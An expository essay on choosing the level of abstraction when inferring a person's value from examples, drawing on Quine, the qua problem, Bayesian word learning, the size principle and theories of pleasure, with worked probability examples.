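# Choosing the level of abstraction when generalising from examples of a value

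## Why examples do not fix the level of a value

People mostly learn what someone else values from examples. A child watches what a parent chooses and praises, and developers train AI systems on records of human choices and judgements. A value also covers cases the learner has never seen, so the learner has to decide how broad a kind the examples stand for. That breadth is the value's level of abstraction, or its level for short. Philosophers of language, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how a learner might find the right level, though their standard examples are nouns such as "dog" rather than values.

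Take a learner who watches a person eat three chocolates and enjoy every one. The learner may reasonably conclude that the person values something here. At least five answers fit what that something is:

1. chocolate's pleasure, meaning the pleasure of eating chocolate and no other;
2. the pleasures of sweet food, which adds honey and ripe peaches;
3. the pleasures of taste, which adds strong cheese and salted nuts;
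4. pleasure as such, which adds a warm bath or a favourite song;
5. all the goods in a life, which adds friendship, knowledge and whatever else makes a life go well, pleasant or not.

### Nested levels and the asymmetry of examples

The levels on this ladder form a value hierarchy, in which each broader value includes the narrower ones below it. Every pleasure of eating chocolate is a pleasure of sweet food (ignoring very dark chocolate), every pleasure of sweet food is a pleasure of taste, and so on. The three chocolates therefore fall under all five levels, as would any further chocolates.

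*Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in children learning nouns. If a child hears the made-up word "fep" for a dog and then for a pig, the child can rule out every meaning narrower than "mammal". If the child hears "fep" only for Labradors, however many, the word could still mean dogs in general, because other dogs may not have come up yet. Jenkins and colleagues loosely call the pig "negative evidence", but it is a positive example that falls outside the narrower meanings. A negative example would be an adult saying that a poodle is not a fep.

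Positive examples can rule out the narrow levels of a value but never the broad ones. Suppose a person values the pleasure of eating chocolates. If the same value also covers eating a peach, then "the pleasure of chocolate" is too narrow. If it covers cheese, "the pleasures of sweet food" is too narrow, and if it covers a warm bath, so is "the pleasures of taste". But no pleasure the person values can rule out "pleasure as such", and no good thing they value can rule out "all the goods in a life". A run of nothing but chocolates may make the broad levels less probable, but only a negative case can rule one out. For example, a person who finds warm baths pleasant but doesn't value that pleasure does not value pleasure as such, or anything broader.

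Mitchell's *Machine Learning* describes the candidate elimination algorithm, which keeps track of all the answers that fit the examples by storing only the most specific and the most general ones. When a positive example falls outside a most specific answer, the algorithm replaces that answer with the smallest generalisation that includes the example. After a learner has seen a person value three chocolates, the most specific answer is the pleasure of chocolate and the most general is all the goods in a life. A fourth chocolate changes neither. A positive example can also remove a most general answer that excludes it, but none will here, because the most general answer includes every good the learner might see the person value.

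A learner who hears both the dog and the pig called "fep" knows that the word covers both, but the things a person enjoys come with no shared label. Someone who loves chocolate and warm baths may hold one broad value or two narrow ones. The learner can use the baths to rule out a narrow value for chocolate only if they have some reason to think that both show the same value.

### Quine on pointing

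The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed both the ambiguity and the need for a tie between examples in "Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis" (1950, reprinted in *From a Logical Point of View*). Ostension is explaining a word by pointing. Quine imagines someone pointing at the river Cayster. The gesture might indicate the river, the water in it at that moment, or any of countless odder collections that include the spot. If the speaker comes back two days later, points again and uses the name "Cayster" both times, the listener can rule out the water, because different water now runs there. But the listener can do so only because the speaker claims to be pointing at the same thing twice. Without that claim, Quine observes, each pointing may pick out a different object.

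Quine then extends the account to general words. Someone who teaches "red" by pointing at red things in various places gives the listener a basis for guessing how far the word reaches, where reach now means "conceptual spread, generality" rather than extent in space and time. This is the level problem, though Quine doesn't call it that. He advises varying the dates of the pointings and their places along the river, so that the listener has a representative sample. Three chocolates are a less representative sample, more like three pointings at one bend of the river on one afternoon.

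However, even pointing to many different spots on the river rules out only the candidates that are too small. The Cayster and the Aegean combined include every spot on the river that a speaker could point to, so pointing cannot rule out that combination. Quine relies on the listener's "own tendency to favor the most natural groupings" to exclude it. That seems reasonable for rivers, but it is much less clear which grouping is the natural one among chocolate, taste and pleasure, and two sensible observers could well disagree.

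Ten years later Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, gave a more radical version. A linguist in an unfamiliar community hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Pointing to the rabbit also points to a brief temporal stage of a rabbit, an undetached rabbit part, and a place where rabbithood appears. All of these are present whenever a rabbit is, so the linguist can't distinguish them by pointing again. The linguist would have to ask something like "Is this the same gavagai as that?", which would already require a good command of the language. Quine also held that the reference of any term is indeterminate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. The chocolate case doesn't depend on such a strong claim. The pleasure of a piece of cheese is a pleasure of taste but not of chocolate, so a suitable observation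 could separate the two values, but a series of chocolates doesn't include one.

### The qua problem

A closer parallel comes from the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and others developed. On this theory, a word for a natural kind gets its reference when a speaker names a sample they perceive, and other speakers then pick the word up. The sample belongs to several kinds at once, so the theory must explain what makes the word refer to one of them and not the others. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) credits Kim Sterelny with naming this the qua problem in 1983 ("qua" is Latin for "as" or "in the capacity of"). *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes the best-known formulation, which Sterelny wrote with Michael Devitt. In it, the sample is an echidna, which is also a monotreme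 (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate, so the new word could refer to any of these kinds.

Devitt and Sterelny themselves answer that the speaker thinks of the sample under some general description, such as "animal species", and that this description selects the kind. Applied to values, this means that the level depends on how the person eating the chocolates thinks of them, not on the chocolates themselves, which seems right. But Reinikainen points to a regress. The term "animal species" must have got its own reference somehow, and if that took a further description, the same question arises about that description. And children learn "dog" before "animal", so they seem to manage without the broader term that the answer requires.

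Reinikainen prefers a purely causal solution. Philosophers have called a property super-explanatory when it explains many of a thing's other properties. Being a cat, with a cat's genome and ancestry, explains why an animal has whiskers, hunts and counts as a mammal, whereas being a mammal does not explain all those features. On this account, the word "cat" therefore attaches to cats rather than to mammals, whatever the speaker has in mind. Jutronić had objected to Richard Miller's earlier causal solution that a speaker who meets a kangaroo also meets a marsupial, so causal contact alone cannot favour either kind. Reinikainen's appeal to explanation is one way to choose between them.

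There is reason to doubt that this breaks the tie for values. Reinikainen makes the claim only for observable natural kinds such as elephants, gold and water. With cats, the narrow kind explains the broad one, but with values the explanation can run either way. One person loves chocolate for something particular to chocolate. Another cares about chocolate only because it is pleasant, so the broad value explains the narrow one. The learner would already have to know the level to know which explanation is correct.

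Devitt himself came to wonder whether the qua problem belongs more to psychology than to philosophy. That suggestion is useful for a learner because psychologists have asked how people actually get from a few examples to a single level of abstraction.

### Scoring hypotheses instead of eliminating them

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum describe a child who hears an adult say "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs by. The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, Max alone, all spotted things or all dogs except Labradors. The child can rule out meanings that conflict with Max and meanings too odd for a common noun, which still leaves the nested candidates (Dalmatians, dogs, mammals, animals). Yet children of two or three do learn such words, often from a handful of positive examples. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that a learner should give each candidate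 a probability instead of ruling it in or out. Bayesian inference is the standard method for doing this.

A hypothesis is one possible answer to what the examples are examples of, and its extension is everything that falls under it. Suppose a newcomer to a town wonders which days a café opens and considers two hypotheses, "weekdays only" and "every day". The extension of the first is the five weekdays, and the extension of the second is all seven days, including those five. The prior is the probability the newcomer gives a hypothesis before observing anything, say 0.8 for "weekdays only" and 0.2 for "every day" (these probabilities are invented).

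One Saturday the newcomer walks past and sees the lights on. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true. If the café opens every day, the lights are sure to be on, and the likelihood is 1. If it closes at weekends, a cleaner still switches them on one Saturday in ten, and the likelihood is 0.1. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the observation is in. Bayes' rule, in the form that Jenkins and colleagues give, is

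P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

where h is the hypothesis, X stands for the observations, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. For weekdays only, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. For every day it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives posteriors of about 0.29 and 0.71. The newcomer now thinks that the café probably opens every day, but has not ruled out the cleaner.

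Without the cleaner, lights on a Saturday would have a likelihood of 0 under the weekdays-only hypothesis, so its posterior would also be 0. The lights would refute that hypothesis, just as a warm bath refutes "pleasures of taste". If the walk were on a Tuesday instead, both hypotheses would make the lights certain, so both likelihoods would be 1 and the posteriors would stay at 0.8 and 0.2. A fourth chocolate likewise leaves the probabilities unchanged if the learner picked it and only watched the reaction. But if the examples are drawn at random from the true kind, the likelihoods differ, and a run of chocolates counts against the broad levels without refuting them (the size principle).

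### What makes a level the right one

A posterior is the probability that a hypothesis is true, so something has to make one level the true one. For a word, the usage of a community does this, so a child who applies "dog" only to Dalmatians is wrong by the standard of English. A single person's value has no such public standard, and the right level is the one at which that person holds it. If someone cares about the pleasure of chocolate but not about other pleasures, then the pleasure of chocolate is the right level, even if most chocolate eaters hold their value at a different level and there is no good argument for stopping there. A learner who settles on another level will do the wrong things on that person's behalf.

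The person may not have settled the matter, though. Many people enjoy chocolate without ever having asked themselves whether what they care about in it extends to cheese, let alone to a concert. Similarly, in the literature on naming, some philosophers hold that a name attaches to whatever kind of thing the speaker implicitly intended, and Jutronić replies that "exactly what is implicitly intended is left unspecified", so appealing to intention does not solve the problem. With values, too, the learner may lack evidence about a level that exists, or there may not yet be a level to find, and more chocolates will not show which. A question might not show it either, because someone who hears "Would a concert do just as well?" may report a view they already had or make up their mind on the spot. If they make up their mind on the spot, the learner can use that level from then on, but the value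 had no level when the person ate the three chocolates.

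## Listing the levels the examples could stand for

A learner has to list the possible levels before scoring them, because Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the list. A hypothesis missing from the list in effect has a prior of 0, and its probability stays at 0 whatever the learner sees. Suppose a learner considers only the pleasure of chocolate, the pleasures of sweet food and pleasure in general. If the person values the pleasures of taste, the learner will still be wrong after three hundred examples.

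Listing every possibility doesn't work either, because the learner finds out nothing about what the person values beyond the examples. Suppose the examples are three chocolates, and the only other things to enjoy are a peach and a warm bath. Four sets include all three chocolates: the chocolates alone, the chocolates with the peach, the chocolates with the bath, and all five things. The peach is in two of the four sets, and so is the bath. A learner who treats the sets as equally probable therefore gives the person a one-half probability of valuing the peach, and the same for the bath. Adding more things to the world doesn't change this, because for every set without the peach there is another that differs only by including it.

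Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner also favours smaller sets, the best hypothesis is always the set that contains only the examples, so the learner doesn't generalise at all. They conclude that a learner has to give most of the logically possible hypotheses a prior of zero or close to it, which leaves the question of which few to keep.

### Clusters of similar things

Xu and Tenenbaum built their own list from people's judgements. Adults rated how similar various animals, vehicles and vegetables were. An algorithm joined the most similar items into clusters, then joined those clusters into larger ones to form a tree. Each cluster became one hypothesis. The tree had the expected clusters for Dalmatians, dogs and animals, and also clusters for mammals and for construction vehicles.

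Other clusters matched no ordinary category. One held two of the three Dalmatians and another held two of the three green peppers, and Xu and Tenenbaum removed both by hand. The cluster for trucks was barely distinct from a slightly larger cluster that also included a long yellow school bus. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the natural category there may be "truck-shaped motor vehicles" rather than trucks.

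Such oddities are easy to spot among trucks and peppers because English already has words for the right categories. A learner has no such check on a person's values. If the ratings put chocolate in a cluster with a blanket and an old film, the person may value quiet evenings at home, or the cluster may just result from which items someone chose to include.

The ratings also depend on which kind of similarity people judge. Two experiences can be similar in their causes, in how they look from outside or in what the person gets from them, and only the last bears directly on the value. A learner could ask for ratings of that kind of similarity, but they would have to come from the person whose value it is. Xu and Tenenbaum used a single tree for everyone, and they doubt that it suited the children in their study. After three examples that spanned a broad category such as animals, adults extended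 the new word to other members of the category 87% of the time and children 62%. The children may have had a different tree, or a less stable one.

### Existing taxonomies

Collecting the ratings is slow. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths estimate in *Constructing a hypothesis space from the Web for large-scale Bayesian word learning* that Xu and Tenenbaum's tree required roughly 400 judgements per participant. They took their own hypotheses from WordNet, a large database of English that links words by relations such as "a poodle is a dog". Each of its 82,115 noun entries became a hypothesis. The extension of an entry was the set of most specific entries below it, so "dog" covered poodles, beagles and so on.

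Abbott and colleagues then asked people to help a cartoon frog find more of the things it called, for example, a "dak". A Bayesian model that used the WordNet list accounted for 98% of the variation in people's average answers for animals, vehicles and vegetables, and 95% for clothing, containers and seats. The fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the answers were averaged over participants and Abbott and colleagues tuned one of the model's settings by hand to match them. But nobody had to write a separate list for each domain. They did find problems with items that have no obvious everyday category. WordNet puts mail boxes and cigar boxes together under "box", and it isn't clear that people do.

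WordNet is a poor fit for values for a different reason. It classifies things by what they are, whereas a value groups them by what someone cares about in them. Chocolate is a food and a concert is an event, so the only heading they share is so general that it also covers many unrelated things. No narrower heading covers what a person might enjoy in both. WordNet has nouns for feelings, such as "pleasure", but chocolate isn't a kind of feeling, so it doesn't appear under them.

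### Inventories of values

A learner could start from a list of values instead. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people across cultures recognise, including hedonism, security, achievement and benevolence, and defined each by the goal behind it. The philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. Both lists classify actions by the reasons for them. If someone gives chocolates to a neighbour who watered their plants, "gratitude" describes what matters about the gift better than "food" does.

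But the entries are all broad. Schwartz wanted to compare the priorities of whole populations, and "hedonism" is specific enough for that. It corresponds roughly to pleasure as such on the chocolate ladder, and the inventory has nothing narrower. Someone who cares only about the pleasure of chocolate would be classed as a mild hedonist. Ross's "gratitude" likewise leaves open whether a person feels bound to repay every kindness or only the large ones.

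The two kinds of list can partly fill each other's gaps. If a learner puts "the pleasure of" in front of each step in a taxonomy of food, the result is close to the first three levels of the ladder: chocolate, sweet food, and taste. Schwartz's hedonism supplies the fourth. The combined list is usable, provided the person values chocolate for the pleasure it gives.

### More than one ladder

The possible levels may not form a single series. A chocolate, for example, can be a gift, a luxury or a comfort, and each of these leads to its own series of more general categories.

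| What the chocolate is to the person | A broader level | Broader still | Further examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something tasty | Pleasures of taste | Pleasure as such | Cheese, then a warm bath |
| A gift | Gifts from friends | Signs of affection | Flowers, then a letter |
| A luxury | Expensive food | Luxuries | Oysters, then a silk scarf |
| A comfort | Comforting food | Whatever soothes | Soup, then an old blanket |

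These ladders cut across one another. Only some chocolates are gifts, and most gifts aren't chocolates. Xu and Tenenbaum's example of the same pattern is a furniture shop, where a new word for a wooden chair could mean the kind of object or the material. Some nouns in WordNet also have more than one parent, though Abbott and colleagues reduced WordNet to a single tree.

Cross-cutting candidates are in one respect easier to separate than nested ones, because a positive example can rule out even a broad candidate if that candidate is on another ladder. Suppose the person buys a cheap chocolate bar on a good day, eats it alone and values the experience just as much as before. That one bar counts against gifts, luxuries and comforts. Three more chocolates from the same friend's expensive box, after three more bad days, would not separate any of these candidates. So a learner gains more from examples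 in different circumstances than from more examples in the same circumstances.

The candidates can also combine. Someone may value chocolate only as a gift, or luxuries only when they taste good. The five levels of the original ladder plus gift, luxury and comfort make eight candidates, and pairing each of the five with each of the three adds another fifteen, for a total of 23. Combinations such as a gift that is also a luxury would add more. A person can also value the same chocolate in two separate ways, so the bar they ate alone doesn't show that they are indifferent to gifts.

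### How wording selects a ladder

A learner who hears the person talk about the examples may be able to rule out most of these candidates. *Children's Inferences in Generalizing Novel Nouns and Adjectives* (Gagliardi, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) tested this with children of about four. A snail puppet who spoke "snail language" pointed at three pictures, for example three striped dachshunds. It called each one "a blick" (a noun) for one group of children and "a blicky one" (an adjective) for the other. The children then circled all the other blicks, or blicky ones, in a new set of pictures.

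The three striped dachshunds fitted seven meanings. Three were kinds (dachshund, dog and animal), one was the property of being striped, and three combined a kind with that property, as in "striped dog". The children saw the same pictures, but the grammar of the word they heard changed what they chose. Those who heard the noun tended to choose only dachshunds, while most of those who heard the adjective chose anything striped, including vehicles.

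Gagliardi and colleagues explain the difference by the words that children already know. They took 363 nouns and 66 adjectives that a child of two and a half is likely to know, and asked adults whether each described a kind, a property or both. On average, 335 of the nouns described kinds and only 4 described properties. Of the adjectives, 61 described properties and 3 described kinds. To turn these counts into probabilities, they added one to each of the three categories, so that no category would have a probability of exactly zero. The probability that a new noun names a kind is then

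(335 + 1) / (363 + 3) ≈ 0.92

and by the same method the probability that a new adjective names a kind is (3 + 1) / (66 + 3), or about 0.06. With a starting probability that low, three dachshunds in a row are not enough to make "dachshund" the favourite meaning of "blicky". A Bayesian model with these probabilities showed the same shift between nouns and adjectives as the children did, although it didn't match their choices exactly.

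The study analysed the answers of only 20 children, and its pictures had just two patterns, stripes and spots, which made the relevant property hard to miss. The property someone cares about in a chocolate is rarely so visible. Still, people give similar clues when they talk about what they like. "She loves chocolate" suggests a kind of food, while "she loves anything comforting" suggests a property that many kinds of thing share. A learner who only watches the person eat doesn't get these clues and has to keep more ladders on the list.

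### Whether "pleasure as such" is a real level

One entry on the list, "pleasure as such", may not describe a level at all. Different kinds of animals have a good deal in common, such as breathing and growing, but it is harder to say what the pleasures of eating chocolate, lying in a hot bath and following a good argument share. They don't seem to share a feeling. If they share nothing else either, "pleasure as such" is a label for a mixed collection, and a learner who has seen some of the collection can't work out what else is in it.

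Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, criticises G. E. Moore and others for assuming that pleasure is one special sensation, and replies that "there simply is no such feeling". The question goes back at least to Plato's *Philebus*, in which Socrates compares pleasures with colours, since black and white are opposites but both are colours. *Identity and Difference in Kind* (Proios, 2025) discusses that passage.

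#### Determinables and determinates

In 1921, the logician W. E. Johnson called a general property such as colour a determinable and its specific forms, such as red and blue, determinates. The terms are relative, because red is a determinate of colour but a determinable with respect to scarlet and crimson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* contrasts this relation with the traditional one between a genus and its species. A species is the genus plus something extra, as in the old definition of a human being as a rational animal. Red is a specific way of being coloured, not colour plus something extra, so taking away the colour leaves nothing.

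Determinates at the same level normally exclude one another, so nothing can be red and blue all over at once. They can also be compared under the determinable they share, as red is closer in colour to orange than to blue. Tastes exclude one another less neatly, since a sauce can be both sweet and sour, as the philosopher David Armstrong noted.

The encyclopedia describes two pigeons that are a good model of two chocolate lovers. Sophie pecks at any red patch, while Alice pecks only at scarlet ones. Both peck at a scarlet patch, so an observer needs another shade of red, such as burgundy, to tell them apart. Every red patch Sophie sees has a specific shade, but she responds to the red rather than the shade. Similarly, a person could value pleasure as such even though every pleasure they have is of some particular kind.

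Some philosophers deny that determinables exist over and above their determinates. On one version of this view, colour is just red or blue or yellow, and so on. If pleasure were such a list, a learner would have to learn each entry separately, because knowing that chocolate and baths are on it would give them little help in working out whether concerts are. But people don't seem to learn colours this way, since they can recognise a new shade as a colour.

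#### Pleasantness as a determinable

Roger Crisp applied the distinction to enjoyment in his 2006 book *Reasons and the Good*. According to Heathwood's review of the book, Crisp holds that the warmth of the sun on one's skin and the cool sweetness of lemonade are two specific ways for a feeling to be enjoyable, just as red and blue are two specific ways of being coloured. The experiences can therefore differ as much as they seem to and still belong to a single level. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2006) classes theories of enjoyment as internalist if they locate it in how an experience feels and externalist if they locate it in an attitude towards the experience, which makes the determinable view internalist.

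If Crisp is right, the only way to learn what makes an experience enjoyable is to encounter many kinds of enjoyable experience and see how they resemble one another, as a child learns "colour" from several colours and not from red alone. Removing everything to do with cocoa from the experience of eating a chocolate would not leave an ingredient common to all enjoyable experiences.

Heathwood objects that the theory doesn't explain why certain feelings are the enjoyable ones. He argues that it makes sense to ask why people enjoy sweet tastes and not bitter ones, whereas nobody expects an answer to "Why is red a color?" Without an account of what makes something enjoyable, a learner has little basis for judging a new experience that doesn't resemble any of the old ones.

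#### Pleasantness as a dimension

Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness might resemble the volume of a sound. A tinkling bell and a honking horn have no ingredient in common, but a listener can rank them by volume. Experiences could likewise vary in pleasantness without sharing a feeling. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* develops this idea under the name "dimensionalism", with pleasure and pain on opposite sides of one scale.

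An early draft of Crisp's paper, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), which predates his determinable view, questions the analogy. People can group loud tinkling with loud honking, and soft tinkling with soft honking, because they can hear how loud a sound is. According to the draft, introspection finds no such property in pleasant experiences, so the original problem returns.

On the dimension view, rankings are the learner's most useful evidence. If the person can readily say that the bath was more pleasant than the chocolate, and the concert more pleasant than either, this is some sign of a common scale. But rankings can be misleading. Heathwood discusses Crisp's example of a woman who says that no amount of lemonade could be as enjoyable as reading *Pride and Prejudice*. Heathwood thinks charity requires taking her to mean that the novel matters more to her or is better. On that reading, a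 learner who took her literally would mistake a judgment about importance or quality for one about pleasantness.

#### Pleasure as an attitude

Feldman's own answer is that a sensation is a pleasure if the person takes pleasure in having it. Pleasures have this attitude in common, and it need not feel like anything in particular. The 2003 draft defends a similar view, that an enjoyable experience is one the person desires while having it, but the desire must be a response to how the experience feels. An artist may want the acute stress of creative work because she thinks it valuable, but it doesn't follow that she enjoys it.

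Heathwood supports an attitude view with cases in which the sensation stays the same while the pleasure comes and goes. The scent of flowers is pleasant at first but can become sickening. A professional taster may no longer enjoy the hundredth wine of the day but can still classify it correctly, which suggests that it still tastes the same to her. Defenders of internalism can reply that when someone feels the pain of stepping barefoot on a tack, the hurt seems to belong to the feeling itself, whatever attitude the person takes to it.

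The wine taster is a difficult case for Crisp, who would have to say that the hundredth wine feels different. The case isn't decisive, since the wine might taste the same while her experience as a whole changes. *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* (2020) argues that even an especially serious version of the heterogeneity problem doesn't defeat theories based on feeling, so the debate remains open.

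On the attitude view, the learner should study the person more than the chocolate. The same truffle can be a pleasure for one person but not for another, and a person may enjoy the first truffle but not the tenth. The learner also has to find out why the person wants the experience, because someone who eats a truffle to please the host may not be enjoying it.

"Pleasure as such" belongs on the list under all three accounts. The accounts agree about most everyday cases but differ in what the learner has to look for. A person can hold a value at this level without a theory of pleasure, just as Sophie can peck at red patches without a theory of colour.

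### Signs that a level is missing

However carefully a learner builds the list, the right answer may not be on it. Suppose the list has only the pleasure of chocolate, the pleasures of sweet food and the pleasures of taste, but the person values chocolate as a comfort. After further examples of soup and salted nuts, the learner favours the pleasures of taste. Then the person wraps up in an old blanket and says it does the same for them as the chocolate did. The blanket is therefore another example of the same value, but none of the listed hypotheses covers it.

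If the learner treats the hypotheses as strict, the blanket has a likelihood of 0 under all three. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then also 0, so the learner can't calculate an answer, which at least shows clearly that the list is incomplete.

Most learners allow for the occasional odd case, however. Xu and Tenenbaum note that people may discount an anomalous example as an outlier. Say the learner expects one example in ten to fall outside the true value because of some mistake or misunderstanding (an invented figure). One blanket is then unremarkable. But suppose that four of the next five examples also fall outside the pleasures of taste: a log fire, a hot-water bottle, a phone call to a sister and a familiar film. If the pleasures of taste were the right level, the probability of at least four such cases in five would be

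5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,200.

The posteriors may not reveal this. They add up to 1 however badly all the hypotheses fit the examples, so the pleasures of taste could still have a posterior of 0.9 because the other two hypotheses fit even worse. The learner has to check separately how often the favoured hypothesis fails to cover a new positive case. If it keeps failing, the exceptions may help the learner find a hypothesis to add. Here they are a blanket, a fire and a call to a sister, which are all comforting, whereas random mistakes would have little in common.

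The sign is harder to see when the list ends in a very broad level. If the list had included all the goods in a life, the first blanket would have moved the learner straight up to that level, and every later example would have fitted it. A sudden jump over several levels is therefore a reason to look for a missing one in between. If the missing level is narrower than the favoured one, every positive example will fit the favoured level, and the learner will notice only that the examples keep coming from a small part of what it covers.

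## Scoring the levels with the size principle

Three chocolates in a row are an odd sample if someone values pleasure in general, but a learner would expect to see only chocolates if the person values only the pleasure of chocolate. The learner can measure that difference by calculating the probability of the examples under each level.

This requires an assumption about how the examples arise. The simplest is that each example is a random draw from the things the person values, all equally likely. Examples often reach a learner in other ways, which changes the likelihoods, but random draws are the usual place to start.

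### The likelihood of a set of examples

Suppose there are five pleasures of eating chocolate, one for each chocolate in the local shop. If the person values only these, a random draw produces the truffle with probability 1/5. If the person values the pleasures of sweet food, of which there are 20 including the five chocolates, the probability is 1/20. In general, if a kind has s members, the probability of drawing any particular member is 1/s.

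Each draw is independent of the others, so the probabilities multiply. The probability of drawing the truffle, then the praline, then the milk chocolate is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125 if the person values only chocolate. If they value all sweet food, it is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000. For n examples and a hypothesis h with s members, the likelihood is

P(X | h) = (1/s)ⁿ if every example falls under h, and 0 if any example falls outside it.

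Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. When two kinds both fit the examples, the smaller one has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Sweet food has four times as many members as chocolate here, so chocolate is ahead by 4 to 1 after one example, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three. (The formula allows the same chocolate to come up twice. If the three have to be different, the advantage is 114 to 1.)

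The formula is based on what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence. If someone values all 20 sweet pleasures and a learner sees three examples drawn at random, all three will be chocolates only one time in 64. If the person values 1,000 pleasures, this will happen one time in 8 million.

### The ladder after one, two and three chocolates

To score the levels, the learner needs a size for each one. The sizes in this table are invented. Every level has the same prior, 20%, so the posteriors depend only on the likelihoods.

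| Level | Size | After one chocolate | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate's pleasure | 5 | 77% | 94% | 98.4% |
| Pleasures of sweet food | 20 | 19% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Pleasures of taste | 100 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Pleasure as such | 1,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| All the goods in a life | 4,000 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The learner starts with no preference between the levels. The likelihoods after one chocolate are 1/5, 1/20, 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/4,000, which add up to 0.26125. Dividing 1/5 by that sum gives the narrowest level a probability of 0.77. After three chocolates, the learner is almost certain of the narrowest level, although all five still fit.

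### A chocolate, a hot bath and a song

Suppose the three examples are a chocolate, a hot bath and a song, and the learner has reason to think they all show the same value. The bath isn't a pleasure of taste, so the three lowest levels have a likelihood of 0. Pleasure as such has a likelihood of (1/1,000)³, and "all the goods in a life" has a likelihood of (1/4,000)³. Pleasure is therefore favoured by 4³, or 64 to 1, and its posterior is about 98.5%.

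After the chocolate alone, pleasure as such had a posterior of only 0.4%. Adding the bath raised it to 94%. The size principle favours the narrowest level that includes all the examples so far, so one varied example can shift the preference to a much more abstract level, even one that looked unlikely at the start.

The move is less abrupt if the learner allows for mistakes. Suppose the learner has seen three chocolates and then a bath, and assumes that one example in a hundred is a mistake that could be any of the 4,000 goods. It still gives chocolate's pleasure a probability of about 98%. A song after the bath lowers this only to about 97%, but after one more pleasure unrelated to food, pleasure as such becomes the most probable value, at about 89%. A learner that has seen more chocolates needs more exceptions before it changes its mind. This is sensible if mistakes really are that common,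 but makes the learner too slow to change if they are rarer.

### Averaging over the levels

A learner usually wants to know about a particular new case, such as whether the person would value a toffee. After one chocolate, the most probable level is chocolate's pleasure, but the learner also gives a 23% probability to levels that include toffee. If it used only the most probable level, it would ignore that 23% and conclude that the toffee has no value to the person.

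Hypothesis averaging keeps it. The learner asks every level whether it includes the new case and adds up the posteriors of those that do:

P(new case is valued | X) = sum of P(h | X) over every h that includes the new case.

Toffee falls under every level except chocolate's pleasure, so after one chocolate, the probability that the person values toffee is 19.1% + 3.8% + 0.4% + 0.1%, or about 23%. After three chocolates, it is about 1.6%. By the same method, the probability for a piece of cheese is about 4% after one chocolate and 0.01% after three.

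After one chocolate, the learner's expectations decline gradually, from 100% for another chocolate to 23% for toffee, 4% for cheese and 0.5% for a hot bath. After three chocolates, they drop steeply between chocolate and everything else. The learner uses the same method in both cases, but the posterior probability is spread over several levels after one example and is nearly all on one level after three.

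### The number game

The original evidence that people generalise like this comes from a guessing game about numbers. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the others, following a rule such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". They saw one or four accepted numbers, supposedly chosen at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

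People who had seen only the number 16 gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated numbers that had something in common with 16 slightly higher, so 8 scored above 9, and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every power of two close to 1 and nearly every other number close to 0. Almost nobody generalised to all even numbers or all numbers under 80, although the four examples also fit those broader categories.

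The size principle explains the change. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) points out that the range contains only 7 powers of two but 50 even numbers. One example favours powers of two by about 7 to 1, and four examples favour them by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1.

A third set of examples, 16, 23, 19 and 20, fits no simple mathematical rule. The ratings declined with distance from the examples and dropped below one half two or three numbers beyond the ends of the range. Many intervals of similar size fit these examples. "Between 16 and 23" contains 8 numbers and "between 15 and 24" contains 10, so four examples favour the smaller interval by only about 2.4 to 1. Averaging over these intervals produces a gradual decline instead of a sharp boundary.

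Tenenbaum's model included 5,083 hypotheses, each either a mathematical property or an interval. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle, which tested only whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, accounted for 74%. A version that kept the size principle but used only the smallest fitting hypothesis, instead of averaging across hypotheses, accounted for 47%. The differences are large, but they come from eight people and a small number of carefully chosen examples, and the full model had two adjustable settings.

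#### Later tests

Xu and Tenenbaum found a similar effect with words. When adults heard a new word for a single object, such as a Dalmatian, they extended it to 76% of the test objects that matched it only at the next broader level, such as other breeds of dog. When they heard the word for three objects of the same specific kind, such as three Dalmatians, they extended it to only 16%, although the extra examples ruled out none of the broader meanings.

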